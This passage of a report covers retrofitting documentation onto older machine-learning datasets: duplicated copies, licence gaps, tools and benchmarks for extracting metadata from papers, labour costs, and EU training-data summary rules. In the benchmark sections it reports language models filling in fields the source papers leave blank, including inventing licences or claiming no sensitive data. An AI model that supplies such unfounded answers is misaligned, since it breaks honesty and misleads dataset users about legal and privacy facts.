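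Publishing the details can be a bad idea even when they exist. A list of ages and genders might identify each radiologist when there are only eight at one hospital. LIDC-IDRI's creators deliberately removed the radiologists' identities, and anyone documenting the dataset later shouldn't try to recover them.

"Not recorded" is a better entry for annotators' demographics than a guess based on their names or writing style, which could be wrong and which the annotators never agreed to. It also saves the next person from searching for the same information again.

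### Copies, dead links and withdrawn datasets

Correcting the description of an old dataset doesn't correct the descriptions of its copies. For example, LiTS, a set of liver scans, also circulates under another name in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. Its scans went into two larger collections, AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and both went into a third, AbdomenAtlas 1.1. If a hospital discovered that it had recorded the wrong scanner for some LiTS patients, the correction would have to reach all of these datasets.

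Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, measured how common such overlaps are among 564,885 scans from 1,034 public datasets. Checksums can't match copies in different file formats, so their software shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and marked each cell as above or below the median brightness. It counted two scans as duplicates if at most 100 of the 4,096 cells differed.

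This simple automatic search found 56,051 pairs of duplicates, fewer than half of the total. Adjustments for particular datasets and tracing by hand found another 62,436. Even the combined total is too low, because people who checked 4,000 pairs that the software had rated as similar but hadn't flagged found 974 more duplicates.

A match shows that two datasets share a scan, but not which of them it came from or whether both got it from a third. That information has to come from papers and curators. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short metadata profile for recording it, which curators can also fill in for existing collections. The profile lists the source datasets, how much of each the collection includes, and how the curators handled duplicates.

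Licence errors spread in a similar way. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 routes, each from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. Of the routes whose dataset had no identifiable licence, 88.8% led to a model that had one. A developer who checks only the model's licence gets no warning about the data. The paper calls this "license laundering", which may be too strong. Courts haven't settled whether a trained model is a derivative of its data, so a publisher may be entitled to license a model even if the rights to the data are unclear.

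One tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model had a licence but its dataset didn't. Documenting those datasets would help many users. Finding every affected model would be harder, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026).

Older datasets and their retrofitted documentation can also disappear from the web. BookCorpus's original download page no longer offers the data. Dodge and colleagues built a public search engine for the text of C4, but they planned to keep it online only until the end of 2021. Many dataset creators have used personal or laboratory websites, which may disappear when a student graduates or a laboratory closes.

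Some datasets go offline for legal reasons. Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, after developers had used it to train models including LLaMA and BloombergGPT. People who use those models still have reason to want a description of Books3. Croissant is poorly suited to describing a withdrawn dataset because it requires a list of files. If the links are dead, a validator that tries to load the data will report an error, even if the description is accurate.

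### Who may describe someone else's dataset

Bandy and Vincent didn't need the BookCorpus creators' permission to publish a datasheet for the dataset, and a Croissant file can be hosted on a different website from the data it describes. It is harder to make sure readers can tell an outsider's description from the creators' own.

A page in the Radiological Society of North America's dataset catalogue mixes information about CheXpert with information about a later study that used it. *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2025) lists three of CheXpert's creators as its authors and has its own permanent identifier, but much of its content comes from a later paper by a different group, which used CheXpert to study bias. Under "Motivation", the page gives the purpose of the bias study. Under "Ethical review", it states that the study was exempt from ethical approval,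 whereas the 2021 datasheet reports that Stanford's ethics board reviewed and approved the work on CheXpert. Both statements can be true because they concern different projects, but a reader who saw only the catalogue page could easily conclude that nobody had reviewed the original dataset.

A retrofitted description would be safer to rely on if it named the person who wrote it, the copy of the data they examined and the source of each answer. Bandy and Vincent did most of this, so readers can judge how far to trust each entry. If the dataset's creators are still active, they should have a chance to correct mistakes. If they don't reply, an outsider's description with clear sources is better than no description.

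Creators can also be wrong, as CheXpert's answer on sensitive data shows. If they had sole control over the metadata, they could more easily hide problems that an outsider might record. There is therefore a good case for allowing both descriptions, as long as it is clear who wrote each one.

Licences are an exception, because documenting a dataset doesn't give anyone the right to use it. The Data Provenance Initiative could report a licence it found in a paper, but it couldn't grant one for the 570 datasets where it found none. BookCorpus still had no declared licence when Jewitt and colleagues studied it in 2026, five years after its datasheet appeared, although it was upstream of 1,695 applications. Its creators couldn't fix this by choosing a licence, because the people who wrote the books hold the rights to the text.

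## Tests of software that writes metadata for existing datasets

People had to read a lot to document BookCorpus or CheXpert, and nobody is likely to do the same for hundreds of thousands of datasets. Software can do part of the work. In 2026 tests, a program that reads data files described the datasets' structure almost exactly as their producers had. Language models that read dataset papers got much of the contextual metadata right, but they can't extract facts that a paper leaves out, and in those cases they sometimes wrote an answer anyway.

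### Structural metadata from the files

Croissant Baker writes metadata without requiring users to upload the dataset. It lists every file in a folder, computes each file's size and checksum, and passes the file to a module for its format, which extracts details such as column names and data types. Croissant Baker then combines the results into a Croissant file and runs MLCommons' validator on it.

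Croissant Baker needs the separate modules because a list of files often doesn't show how the data fits together. In one common research format, for example, a heart recording consists of a header, a file of measurements and sometimes a file of annotations. Croissant Baker grouped 213 such files into 71 recordings and found the sampling rate in the headers. For medical scans, it saves time and memory by reading only the header and skipping the image.

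To measure accuracy, the program's developers compared its output with reference descriptions from other sources. If *F* is the set of fields in the reference and *M* is the set of fields that appear in both descriptions, the two main measures are:

- field recovery = |*M*| / |*F*|
- type agreement = (fields in *M* with matching data types) / |*M*|

Strict type agreement requires identical types, while "semantic" agreement also accepts closely related ones, such as two names for whole numbers. If the reference for the New York weather readings has five columns, and a program finds four of them and gets their types right, field recovery is 80% but type agreement is 100%. High type agreement therefore doesn't show that the program found every column.

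One test used 25 datasets drawn at random from the 2025 NeurIPS track, across 11 subject areas. Croissant Baker produced a valid file for 24 of them. It had no module for the other dataset's format and stopped with an error message. Semantic type agreement with the dataset authors' files was 97.9%, but *Croissant Baker* doesn't report field recovery for this test. All 25 datasets were on Hugging Face, which generates Croissant files automatically, so the test probably compared Croissant Baker's output mostly with Hugging Face's.

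A test on Open Targets, a database for drug research, is more convincing because the database's producers wrote their own Croissant metadata. Croissant Baker recovered all 819 field names and matched 798 of the types (97.4%). In the other 21 cases, the producers had labelled columns of whole numbers as decimals, so the program was arguably right. But in a sample of ten synthetic patient records, it wrongly labelled a field as whole numbers because the sample contained no decimals, which the standard for health records allows in that field.

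The program also processed MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, in seconds. But it doesn't identify how tables relate to each other, such as whether a code in one table refers to a row in another. It also infers some data types from a sample of rows, so its developers recommend checking columns with irregular formatting.

None of these results concern the RAI fields, which the user has to supply along with the description, creator and licence. In the developers' example, the user types "Demo subset; not for clinical decisions" as the limitation of a small version of MIMIC-IV. The developers chose to leave these fields to the user so that every value would come either from the files or from the user.

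### A benchmark for reading dataset papers

For older datasets, the paper that introduced the data is often the best public source of contextual metadata. Arda and colleagues built a benchmark, CroissantMiner, to test how well language models can extract it. The benchmark covers 30 Croissant fields, including all 20 RAI fields, in 602 papers. People checked 102 of these papers, and only a language model labelled the other 500.

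The checked answers also began as drafts by a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which proposed a value for each field. Twenty-two volunteers compared the drafts with the papers, rated them as correct, partially correct or not correct, and supplied corrections. At least three people rated each of the 3,060 answers, and 83.4% of the 9,595 ratings were "correct". A majority vote settled 95% of the answers, and the authors decided the rest. They revised 191 answers in a later audit.

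The reference answers include only information from the dataset's paper. If the licence appears on the dataset's Hugging Face page but not in the paper, the correct answer for the licence is blank. This makes the benchmark a fair test of reading, but penalises a system that finds the right licence elsewhere.

### How much the papers contain

NeurIPS's minimal set includes several of the topics that papers cover well, such as limitations and uses. Coverage of other fields is much lower:

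| Information | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read by a model |
|---|---|---|
| How the creators filled in missing values | 4% | 2% |
| What data is missing | 13% | 5% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| How raw annotations became final labels | 67% | 43% |

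These percentages limit how much metadata anyone can recover from papers. If 43% of papers describe the annotators, even a perfect model or a human expert reading the papers could fill in that field for at most 43 of every 100 datasets.

*MeXtract* (2025), a paper on extracting metadata with small models, notes that a licence may be on GitHub or Hugging Face instead of in the dataset's paper. The Data Provenance Initiative found licences for 69% of its datasets by searching papers and sites like these. Collection dates and methods for filling gaps in the data are less likely to be on a hosting site, so somebody would usually have to ask the creators.

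A percentage can be low because the information doesn't apply to some datasets, not because it has been lost. A dataset without missing values needs no explanation of how its creators filled them in, and one that software labelled has no annotators to describe. Papers also often include some facts that an outsider might assume only the creators know. For instance, two thirds of the checked papers explain how the creators analysed the annotations or settled disagreements.

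Older datasets in general are probably less well documented than these popular ones, all of which have a paper. Even within the sample, the 500 papers that a program selected covered an average of 18.7 of the 30 fields, compared with 21.7 for the 102 chosen by hand. Part of that difference arose because the volunteers doing the checking had to decide whether each dataset was still being updated, while the model usually left that field blank.

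### How well the models did

Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers, scoring each field from 0 to 1. They scored core fields with fixed rules, such as requiring an exact match for the licence. For RAI fields, another language model, GLM-5, compared each answer with the reference and gave full, half or no credit. A system scored zero on a field if it left the field blank when the paper had the answer, or filled it in when the paper didn't. Fields correctly left blank didn't count.

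Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.709, when it read the whole paper and filled in all 30 fields in one go. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.699, too close to say which of the two is better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.665, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 0.391. Answers can earn partial credit and correct blanks earn nothing, so an average of 0.709 doesn't mean that 71% of the fields were right.

The average also hides large differences between fields. These are Sonnet 4.6's scores for some of them:

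| Field | Score | Test papers with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 0.98 | 88 |
| Source of the data | 0.96 | 88 |
| Collection process | 0.94 | 88 |
| Limitations | 0.87 | 85 |
| Annotator demographics | 0.73 | 38 |
| Biases | 0.66 | 68 |
| Labels per item | 0.55 | 53 |
| Sensitive information | 0.53 | 26 |
| Licence | 0.42 | 22 |

The model scored highest on topics that nearly every paper discusses. It scored much lower on licences and sensitive information, where mistakes could have legal consequences.

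Splitting the work into several steps made the results worse. Arda and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, here with Sonnet 4.6 throughout:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the whole paper and fill in every field at once | 0.709 |
| Let the model choose its own steps and tools | 0.652 |
| Give five groups of fields to five separate calls | 0.647 |
| Plan, extract, then check long answers against quotations | 0.624 |
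| Find relevant passages, then extract from those alone | 0.566 |

The single reading also performed best with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it cost less in nearly every comparison. The main problem with the divided methods was that they missed information. When a paper contained the answer to an RAI field, Sonnet 4.6 left the field blank 2.4% of the time in a single reading, but between 10.9% and 14.8% with the other methods. For MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the call responsible for annotator demographics left that field empty. Other calls found the phrase "graduate and undergraduate students" but put it under data collection and the annotation protocol.

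The benchmark's rule about licences was a little unfair to some of these methods. Three of the four could look up information on Hugging Face, and they scored between 0.13 and 0.27 for licences. The fourth, which used only the paper, scored 0.48. Some of the licences marked wrong for the first three may well have been correct. The rule doesn't explain those methods' lower scores for RAI fields, which account for two thirds of the average.

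The leading models in the test already have successors. These will probably score higher, since larger models did better in Qwen3, the one family where Arda and colleagues isolated the effect of size. Qwen3's score rose from 0.376 with 4 billion parameters to 0.528 with 32 billion, and almost all of the gain came from the RAI fields. The benchmark has a leaderboard for new systems.

### Incomplete, misplaced and invented answers

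When the volunteers found a problem with a draft, the answer was usually incomplete (43.0% of the flagged ratings) or in the wrong field (19.5%). They classed only 9.7% of the problems as invented information, or about 1.6% of all ratings. An incomplete answer can still be useful. For example, one system listed web scraping as a data collection method for a programming benchmark but missed that its creators had also used software collection.

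Earlier models also misplaced answers. In their 2024 experiment with 12 data papers, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got the licence right in only one. It tended to confuse the licence for the data with the one the journal prints for the article. When a paper didn't clearly describe the source of the data, models could mistake the authors' affiliation for the place of collection. Nearly all the unfaithful answers used information from the paper, so checking that the words appear there would not catch them.

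In that experiment, GPT-3.5 had an overall accuracy of 81%, and an open model, Flan-UL2, had 69%. CroissantMiner's lower scores don't mean that models have since got worse, because CroissantMiner leaves correct blanks out of the score, while Giner-Miguelez and colleagues counted a correct "not stated" as a success. *MOLE* (2025) describes another system, which extracts 32 attributes based on a catalogue of Arabic datasets. Its best result, 67%, isn't directly comparable with either.

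Models have trouble recognizing when a paper lacks the information for a metadata field, and they tend to fill in the field anyway. In the CroissantMiner test, scores were lower for papers that documented less. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.789 on the best-documented quarter of papers to 0.694 on the worst-documented quarter, while paper length made no measurable difference.

Suppose a paper about street photographs doesn't discuss privacy. A model filling in rai:personalSensitiveInformation might sensibly guess that the pictures could show identifiable faces, but readers would assume the creators had reported this. If the model wrote instead that the dataset contained no sensitive information, it would be giving readers an assurance that isn't in the paper.

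The 1.6% figure for invented answers probably understates this risk. It comes from one model's drafts, and Arda and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers partly reflect which fields that model left blank.

### How much a draft influences its reviewers

To see how much the first draft mattered, Arda and colleagues had people check ten of the papers again, this time starting with drafts from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930. The score for Sonnet 4.5, which had written the original drafts, fell from 0.824 to 0.634.

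The ranking of the other systems stayed much the same, which is reassuring for the benchmark. Human review looks less reliable, because the reviewers' final answers stayed close to whichever draft they saw, even though the papers and instructions were the same. Some of this is harmless, since a field can have more than one good answer, with different amounts of detail. But reviewers may also accept omissions they would have noticed if they had started from a blank form.

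GLM-5, the model that judged the RAI answers, agreed with the human verdict on 71.5% of the 200 answers checked, about as often as two people agreed with each other (72.0%). It was more lenient than the human verdict in 45 of the 57 disagreements. The RAI scores may therefore be somewhat generous, although the check deliberately included extra difficult cases.

Other tests also use language models as judges. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which covers documentation for models rather than datasets, reports that language models checked the generated cards against the original files and judged more than half entirely correct, with only a few errors in the others. The paper warns that a generated card can closely resemble the original and still contain fabricated details.

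Agreement between models isn't a reliable check that an answer is well supported, either. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets. Three models wrote similar entries for ethical considerations, but mostly because the documents contained little on the subject.

### Converting old metadata to a standard

Some older datasets already have metadata, but it is outdated or inconsistent. This metadata is easier for software to handle because the facts are present, and the software mainly needs to find the right field and the standard term. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) tested a program on this task, using 839 records of experiments on human tissue. It compared the program's values with those from a biologist who had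 already converted the records by hand.

When the language model had only field names and the names of the relevant vocabularies, 56% of the values it supplied matched the expert's (a precision of 0.56), and it reproduced 51% of the expert's values (a recall of 0.51). After the team let it retrieve the full metadata template and search official lists of biomedical terms, precision rose to 0.93 and recall to 0.85.

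One old record listed the DNA sequencer as "NovaSeq", which matched several official terms. The program chose "NovaSeq 6000" based on the reagent kit listed elsewhere in the record. Its instructions were to leave a field empty if it couldn't find a valid term, and it logged any old information that didn't fit the new template. These rules are sensible for retrofitting because they preserve old information without forcing it into the wrong field.

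External tools helped here, although dividing the work had hurt performance in the CroissantMiner test. The tools probably helped because they supplied the exact list of permitted terms, which the model lacked, while the model still had access to the whole record. The results may not carry over fully to more varied collections, because the 839 records contained 28,257 field values but only 1,875 distinct combinations of experiment type, field and value.

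*From archive to resource* (2026) describes a related process for old study reports in PDF form. A language model extracts the metadata, experts correct it, and the team uses their corrections to improve the extraction, so a correction to one report can prevent the same mistake in the next.

### SetGo and the value of asking a person

SetGo, a program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, finds gaps in a dataset's metadata and asks a scientist to fill them. Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer tested it on metadata for four scientific datasets (*SetGo*, 2026). The program checks up to 15 parts of the FAIR principles and gives each 1, 2 or 3 points. The overall score is the average number of points divided by three.

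| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 57% | 91% |
| Proteins | 57% | 81% |
| Materials | 55% | 87% |
| Nuclear fusion | 52% | 82% |

The lowest possible score is 33%, so the starting records were weaker than their percentages make them look. The "after" scores show what is possible when a scientist has all the missing information, which Wilkinson and colleagues call a ceiling. In the climate example, the scientist had to supply only a permanent identifier, a licence and the source of the data. If a dataset's creators have disappeared, there may be nobody who can supply even those three items.

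The protein dataset gained less because the licence terms it inherited didn't match any standard licence. SetGo left those terms for the institution to review. Its language-model interface asks the user to confirm identifiers, licences and sources so that the model can't invent them. If a dataset has no identifier yet, the program lists getting one as a task instead of inserting a placeholder.

The gains are partly circular, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, because SetGo recommends changes and then scores the result by its own rules. The rules come from published standards, but nobody has yet tested whether people find or reuse the improved datasets more often. FAIR scores also cover little of what many RAI fields record, so a dataset could score 91% without any information about its annotators or biases.

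### Publishing drafts or leaving fields empty

The best argument for publishing machine-written drafts is that most older datasets are unlikely to get anything better. Much of the information is already in papers, but search engines can't filter on it there. Incomplete answers were the most common error, and a draft that lists two of the three ways people collected the data is more useful than an empty field.

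A fluent but wrong answer may stop a careful reader from looking elsewhere, and other programs can copy it. Arda and colleagues conclude that their best system isn't good enough to work unattended. They recommend that it write a draft for the dataset's creators, who would concentrate on the fields where models do worst and explicitly approve the fields that human readers often interpret differently.

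That works well for a new submission. For an older dataset, the reviewer may be an outsider who knows only what is in the paper. The experiment with GPT-5.4's drafts suggests that such a reviewer should answer the hardest questions before seeing the model's answers. The draft should also quote the passage that supports each answer, because checking a quotation is much quicker than searching a whole paper.

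The benchmark's scoring is a poor guide to how cautious a program should be, because it counts an invented licence and a missed licence as equally bad. A company that relies on an invented licence could be sued, while a missed one only means further checking. The method that checked long answers against quotations scored lower overall and left more fields blank. A version of it might still be better for licences and sensitive information, although the published scores don't show how many invented answers it prevented.

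Publishers could release machine-written draft descriptions of the collection process, data sources and intended uses immediately if they clearly labelled them as machine-written. A person should check the fields on licences, sensitive information and biases before release. If the paper doesn't give the information for a field, publishers should enter "not stated in the paper" rather than leave it blank. Anyone who later measures coverage would have to exclude those entries, or the datasets would appear better documented than they are.

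## What retrofitting costs in time and money

People have measured only the easier parts of retrofitting. Most volunteers in one trial took 15 to 30 minutes to look up 16 fields for a popular dataset, and running a good language model on a dataset paper costs about 13 cents. Nobody seems to have published how many hours it takes to trace an old consent form or get an answer from a dataset's creators. Biomedical projects have the most experience with this kind of work, but they report how many months it took and rarely the hours worked or the money spent.

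### Where the 15 to 30 minutes comes from

*Croissant Baker* reports that writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, while its own program runs in under 33 seconds. The manual figure comes from the trial in which nine volunteers described ten popular datasets. Akhtar and colleagues report in an appendix that most participants took that long per dataset.

The volunteers, though, filled in only part of a Croissant file: ten core fields and six RAI fields. Their template had no file list, checksums, columns or data types, which Croissant Baker generates. The program leaves most of the volunteers' 16 fields to its user. The two times are therefore for different jobs, and a publisher who wants a complete file has to do both. Croissant Baker described the 31 tables of hospital records in MIMIC-IV in 13.3 seconds on a laptop. Writing that description by hand would surely take much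 longer than half an hour.

The volunteers also timed themselves, after reading in the instructions that the task takes about 15 minutes. That estimate may have influenced how long they spent or what they reported. They were to write "Unknown" if the existing documentation didn't contain an answer, so they didn't have to email a dataset's creators or search for a contract. The template also left out 14 of the 20 RAI fields.

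The figure is a reasonable estimate for someone who already knows Croissant and is making a quick first pass over a well-documented dataset, but a careful description would take longer.

### The price of a machine-written draft

Arda and colleagues estimated what their systems cost per paper from the amount of text each model processed and the providers' list prices. These are the results for some of the models that read the whole paper once and filled in 30 fields:

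| Model | Benchmark score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.709 | $0.126 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.699 | $0.269 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.665 | $0.093 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.625 | $0.063 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.575 | $0.008 |

At these prices, drafts for 500,000 papers would cost $63,000 with the best-scoring model and $4,000 with the cheapest in the table. Splitting Sonnet 4.6's work across five calls raised its cost to $0.726 per paper and lowered its score.

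Checking takes the most work. Arda and colleagues' volunteers made about 94 ratings per paper, or just over three for each field. The median volunteer made 461 ratings. Collecting the ratings took seven rounds in March and April 2026, partly because some fields still had too few raters and two volunteers stopped before finishing. The volunteers were unpaid, and eight of them are co-authors of the paper, which doesn't report how many hours they worked.

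Assuming each rating takes a minute and a reviewer's time costs $50 an hour including overheads, checking one paper would take 94 minutes and cost about $78, roughly 600 times as much as the draft. A benchmark needs unusually careful checking, but one reviewer might be enough for ordinary metadata. That would still cost $25 per paper, so cheaper models would hardly change the total.

### An estimate for Hugging Face

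If each of the 500,000 or so datasets on Hugging Face took as long as those in the volunteer trial, the calculation would be:

- 500,000 × 0.25 hours = 125,000 hours
- 500,000 × 0.5 hours = 250,000 hours

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 70 to 140 person-years. Using the Open Data Institute's higher count of 800,000 datasets would increase the total by 60%.

The result depends heavily on which datasets people examine and what they try to find out about them. Only the first row of this table uses a measured time. The other times are assumptions, as is the rate of $50 an hour used for all the labour costs.

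| Plan | Datasets | Time for each | Total hours | Person-years | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the trial's 16 fields by hand | 500,000 | 15–30 minutes | 125,000–250,000 | 69–139 | $6.3–12.5 million |
| Research the contextual fields in depth | 500,000 | 4 hours | 2,000,000 | 1,111 | $100 million |
| Check all 30 fields of a machine draft | 500,000 | 30 minutes | 250,000 | 139 | $12.5 million |
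| Check only licence, sensitive information and biases in a draft | 500,000 | 6 minutes | 50,000 | 28 | $2.5 million |
| Research the most downloaded datasets in depth | 82 | 40 hours | 3,280 | 1.8 | $164,000 |

Checking a full draft takes as long here as the slower volunteers took without one, but covers nearly twice as many fields. To save time, reviewers would have to spend well under a minute per field or skip some fields. Skipping fields is risky if reviewers also miss errors in the ones they check, as people who start from a draft sometimes do.

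The 82 datasets in the last row accounted for 80% of Hugging Face downloads when Yang and colleagues counted them in March 2023. A newer list would contain different datasets and probably be longer or shorter. But even if it were ten times as long, spending a week on each dataset would cost less than the quickest plan for the whole site.

The estimates for the whole site also assume that there is information to look up, but most datasets on Hugging Face had no documentation when researchers last counted. For many of them, a volunteer would write "Unknown" in most fields and finish in five minutes, which would lower the cost but not help anyone much. Many uploads are probably tests or private experiments that nobody else needs described.

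The work would continue after the backlog was cleared, because users add 32,000 datasets every month. At 15 to 30 minutes each, keeping up with them would take 8,000 to 16,000 hours a month, or 53 to 107 people working full time.

### What biomedical projects report

Biomedical researchers have spent years reworking older data to meet the FAIR principles, a process they call FAIRification. Their reports are a better guide to which tasks take up the time than to how much time a project needs.

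*Lessons learned from implementing FAIRification workflows in diabetes research in Germany* (Inau, Dedié and colleagues, 2026) compares two published procedures for making data FAIR by applying both to the core data set of the German Center for Diabetes Research. The data set is a list of 147 items, such as blood pressure and date of diagnosis, that the centre's clinical studies record in a standard way, and it contains no patient data. The general seven-step procedure and the ten-step procedure for health research took similar resources and led to the same FAIR rating.

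The team applied both procedures to the same list and counted steps it had completed for the first, such as choosing a licence, towards the second, which weakens the comparison. Two separate teams might have needed quite different amounts of time.

The work required many meetings between data owners and specialists over several months. Inau and colleagues don't give the hours or the cost, and they say the right amount to invest is an open question. Agreeing on what each item meant and which standard medical code to use was a "substantial clerical burden", but the later steps took comparatively little time. Registering the list on an existing portal completed several steps at once, because the portal required a licence and handled versions and indexing.

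*FAIR in action* (Welter, Juty and colleagues, 2023) describes FAIRplus, a project that helped 17 European drug and health research projects improve their data. Small teams worked in three-month cycles, each with a single goal, because longer cycles tended to leave the tasks vague. The paper doesn't specify how large the teams were or how much of their time they spent on this. If three people worked full time, one cycle would take 1,350 hours of work, at least 2,700 times as long as the volunteers spent on a popular machine learning dataset.

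Most of that gap comes from differences in the work. The FAIRplus teams mapped data to medical vocabularies, assigned permanent identifiers and sometimes moved the data to a new host, while a Croissant file leaves the data unchanged. But FAIRplus looked for projects whose staff were still available to explain the data, and its goals didn't include describing annotators or biases. The biomedical figures could be far too high for a simple image dataset and too low for a dataset whose creators can't be reached.

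Figures are lacking partly because researchers have had no standard way to record this effort. *Perceptions and behavior of clinical researchers and research support staff* describes a survey whose designers found no existing questionnaire on how much effort clinical researchers had spent making their data FAIR. They used a four-point scale, which can't be converted into hours.

Several other costs also seem to be unmeasured:

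- finding a dataset's former staff, and how often they reply
- legal advice on licences, consent and data protection
- reviewing machine-written drafts, beyond the number of ratings
- filling in the 14 RAI fields that the volunteer trial left out
- keeping a description up to date and correcting copies of the dataset

The legal costs could be the largest for medical data. Welter and colleagues report that difficulties with data-access agreements delayed several of their efforts.

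### Choosing which datasets to retrofit

With costs this uncertain, choosing the right datasets probably matters more than working slightly faster. According to *Selection of data sets for FAIRification in drug discovery and development* (Alharbi, Gadiya and colleagues, 2022), the cost of reworking a dataset depends on legal agreements, the quality of the existing metadata, the available software and whether the organisation has skilled staff. The value of reworking it depends on whether the data is unusual, concerns a priority such as antibiotic resistance, can be combined with other data and has a "scientific champion", a person who knows the data and can explain it.

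FAIRplus used these ideas to choose among more than 120 research projects. A program collected dates, partners and topics from public factsheets, and the team sorted the projects by whether they were ongoing, nearly complete or complete. The team then looked for active projects with people willing to help, because its pilot studies had shown that access to them was crucial. It scored projects from 1 to 4 on societal value, scientific value and technical condition, and selected 15.

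This method is sensible for a project that has to deliver results, but it favours datasets that are easy to retrofit. A dataset with no reachable creators would score badly even if thousands of people used it. Alharbi and colleagues acknowledge that retrospective work can be complicated or impossible after data loss or poor data management.

The number of people affected would be a better starting point for deciding which machine learning datasets to retrofit first. Download counts give a rough idea of that number, although they miss people who use the data through a larger collection or a trained model. A retrofitter should also give priority to a dataset if its creators are about to retire or their laboratory is closing.

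Deciding in advance when to stop retrofitting also helps. Welter and colleagues recommend aiming for "FAIR enough", since some improvements cost a lot and benefit few people. The team on CARE, one of their projects, wanted other researchers to be able to reuse its data on how chemical compounds behave in tests. Among other steps, the team added an explicit licence and submitted the data to an established public database, and the data rose from level 0 to level 3 on the FAIRplus scale. Someone retrofitting a photograph collection could settle the licence and check for sensitive information first, and leave minor processing details for later.

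### Documenting at creation or later

Documenting a dataset almost certainly takes less time and money when people do it as they create the dataset, while the records are still available. Inau and colleagues found retrospective work cumbersome with both procedures and recommend planning for FAIR data from the start of a project. But they didn't test early documentation, so their study doesn't show how much it would save.

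USGS, the US government's earth-science agency, describes a biologist who kept data on a personal workstation and then moved to another office, where nobody understood how the files were organised. A specialist spent a month salvaging what was left, at a cost of $4,000, and some of the data was lost for good. Another office hired a contractor for a survey without specifying the right data standards, and had to spend $65,000 repeating it. These examples show that poor data management can be expensive, but they can't be used to estimate the average cost, because an agency that wants to promote good practice will naturally pick memorable failures.

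Waiting to document datasets can also save money, because most never find many users. Suppose that documenting a dataset later costs *k* times as much as documenting it at creation, but only a share *p* of datasets ever need it. Waiting is then cheaper overall if *p* × *k* is less than 1. If one dataset in 20 needs documentation, documenting everything at the start is cheaper only if doing it later costs more than 20 times as much per dataset.

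This calculation leaves out facts that nobody can recover later and any harm to people before the documentation exists. It also treats documentation as a single job, though some facts are lost much sooner than others. A creator could spend ten minutes saving the consent form, the annotators' pay and the collection dates in a plain text file, and leave the rest until people start using the dataset. That would avoid most of the work of documenting unused datasets while keeping the information that is hardest to replace.

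### Who pays

The creators of older datasets often struggle to pay for retrofitting because their grants have usually ended. Welter and colleagues found that owners of legacy projects were reluctant to take part because they lacked staff, knowledge and money.

Hosting sites can do some of the work cheaply because one improvement to their software changes every file. In 2024, when Akhtar and colleagues collected Croissant files from Hugging Face, about 25% were invalid. Correcting a fault in the program that generates the files could repair thousands of them at once. A site could also afford machine-written drafts for its most popular datasets. It would be less willing to pay people to check the drafts, and it might not want to be responsible for a mistake about a licence.

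Users of older datasets already spend time finding missing metadata, but they duplicate each other's work. If 200 companies each spend two hours investigating the same dataset's licence, they spend 400 hours on an answer that one of them could have published. But a company has little reason to share its legal research with competitors, and it may worry about the consequences of publishing a wrong answer.

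Because the benefits are spread across so many users, there is a good case for public funding. FAIRplus, for example, was funded by a European public-private programme for medical research. The European Commission's *Cost of not having FAIR research data* (2018), a PwC study cited by Inau and colleagues, estimates that the lack of FAIR research data costs the European research economy €10.2 billion. The figure covers research in general, so it can't show how much Europe would save by documenting older machine learning datasets.

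Funders would still have to decide how to spend the money. Inau and colleagues point out that funders may prefer to pay for one complete round of work, while the people doing it may prefer gradual improvements. *Initiatives, Concepts, and Implementation Practices*, a review of FAIR work in health research, also raises the choice between training an organisation's own staff and hiring outside experts. A university that releases new datasets every year would probably benefit from trained staff. For a fixed list of old datasets, it would make more sense to hire a few specialists for a year or two and pay the original creators for their time answering questions.

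## Laws that require records of data already collected

Governments can pay for the documentation of older data or require companies to supply it. The European Union and California now require AI companies to publish descriptions of their training data, however old the data is. The descriptions can be fairly general, and the company that releases a model has to provide them, though it often didn't make the datasets.

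### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider that puts such a model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and a few details of processing, such as how the provider removed illegal content.

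The amount of detail depends on the source:

- Providers must name and link each large public dataset. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as text or images, that went into the model. A general description is enough for the rest.
- If a provider scraped websites itself, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
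- For content under a commercial licence from its rights holders, the provider only has to tick boxes for whether it has such licences and what kinds of data they cover.
- If the provider hired people to label data, it describes the result in a text box for other sources.

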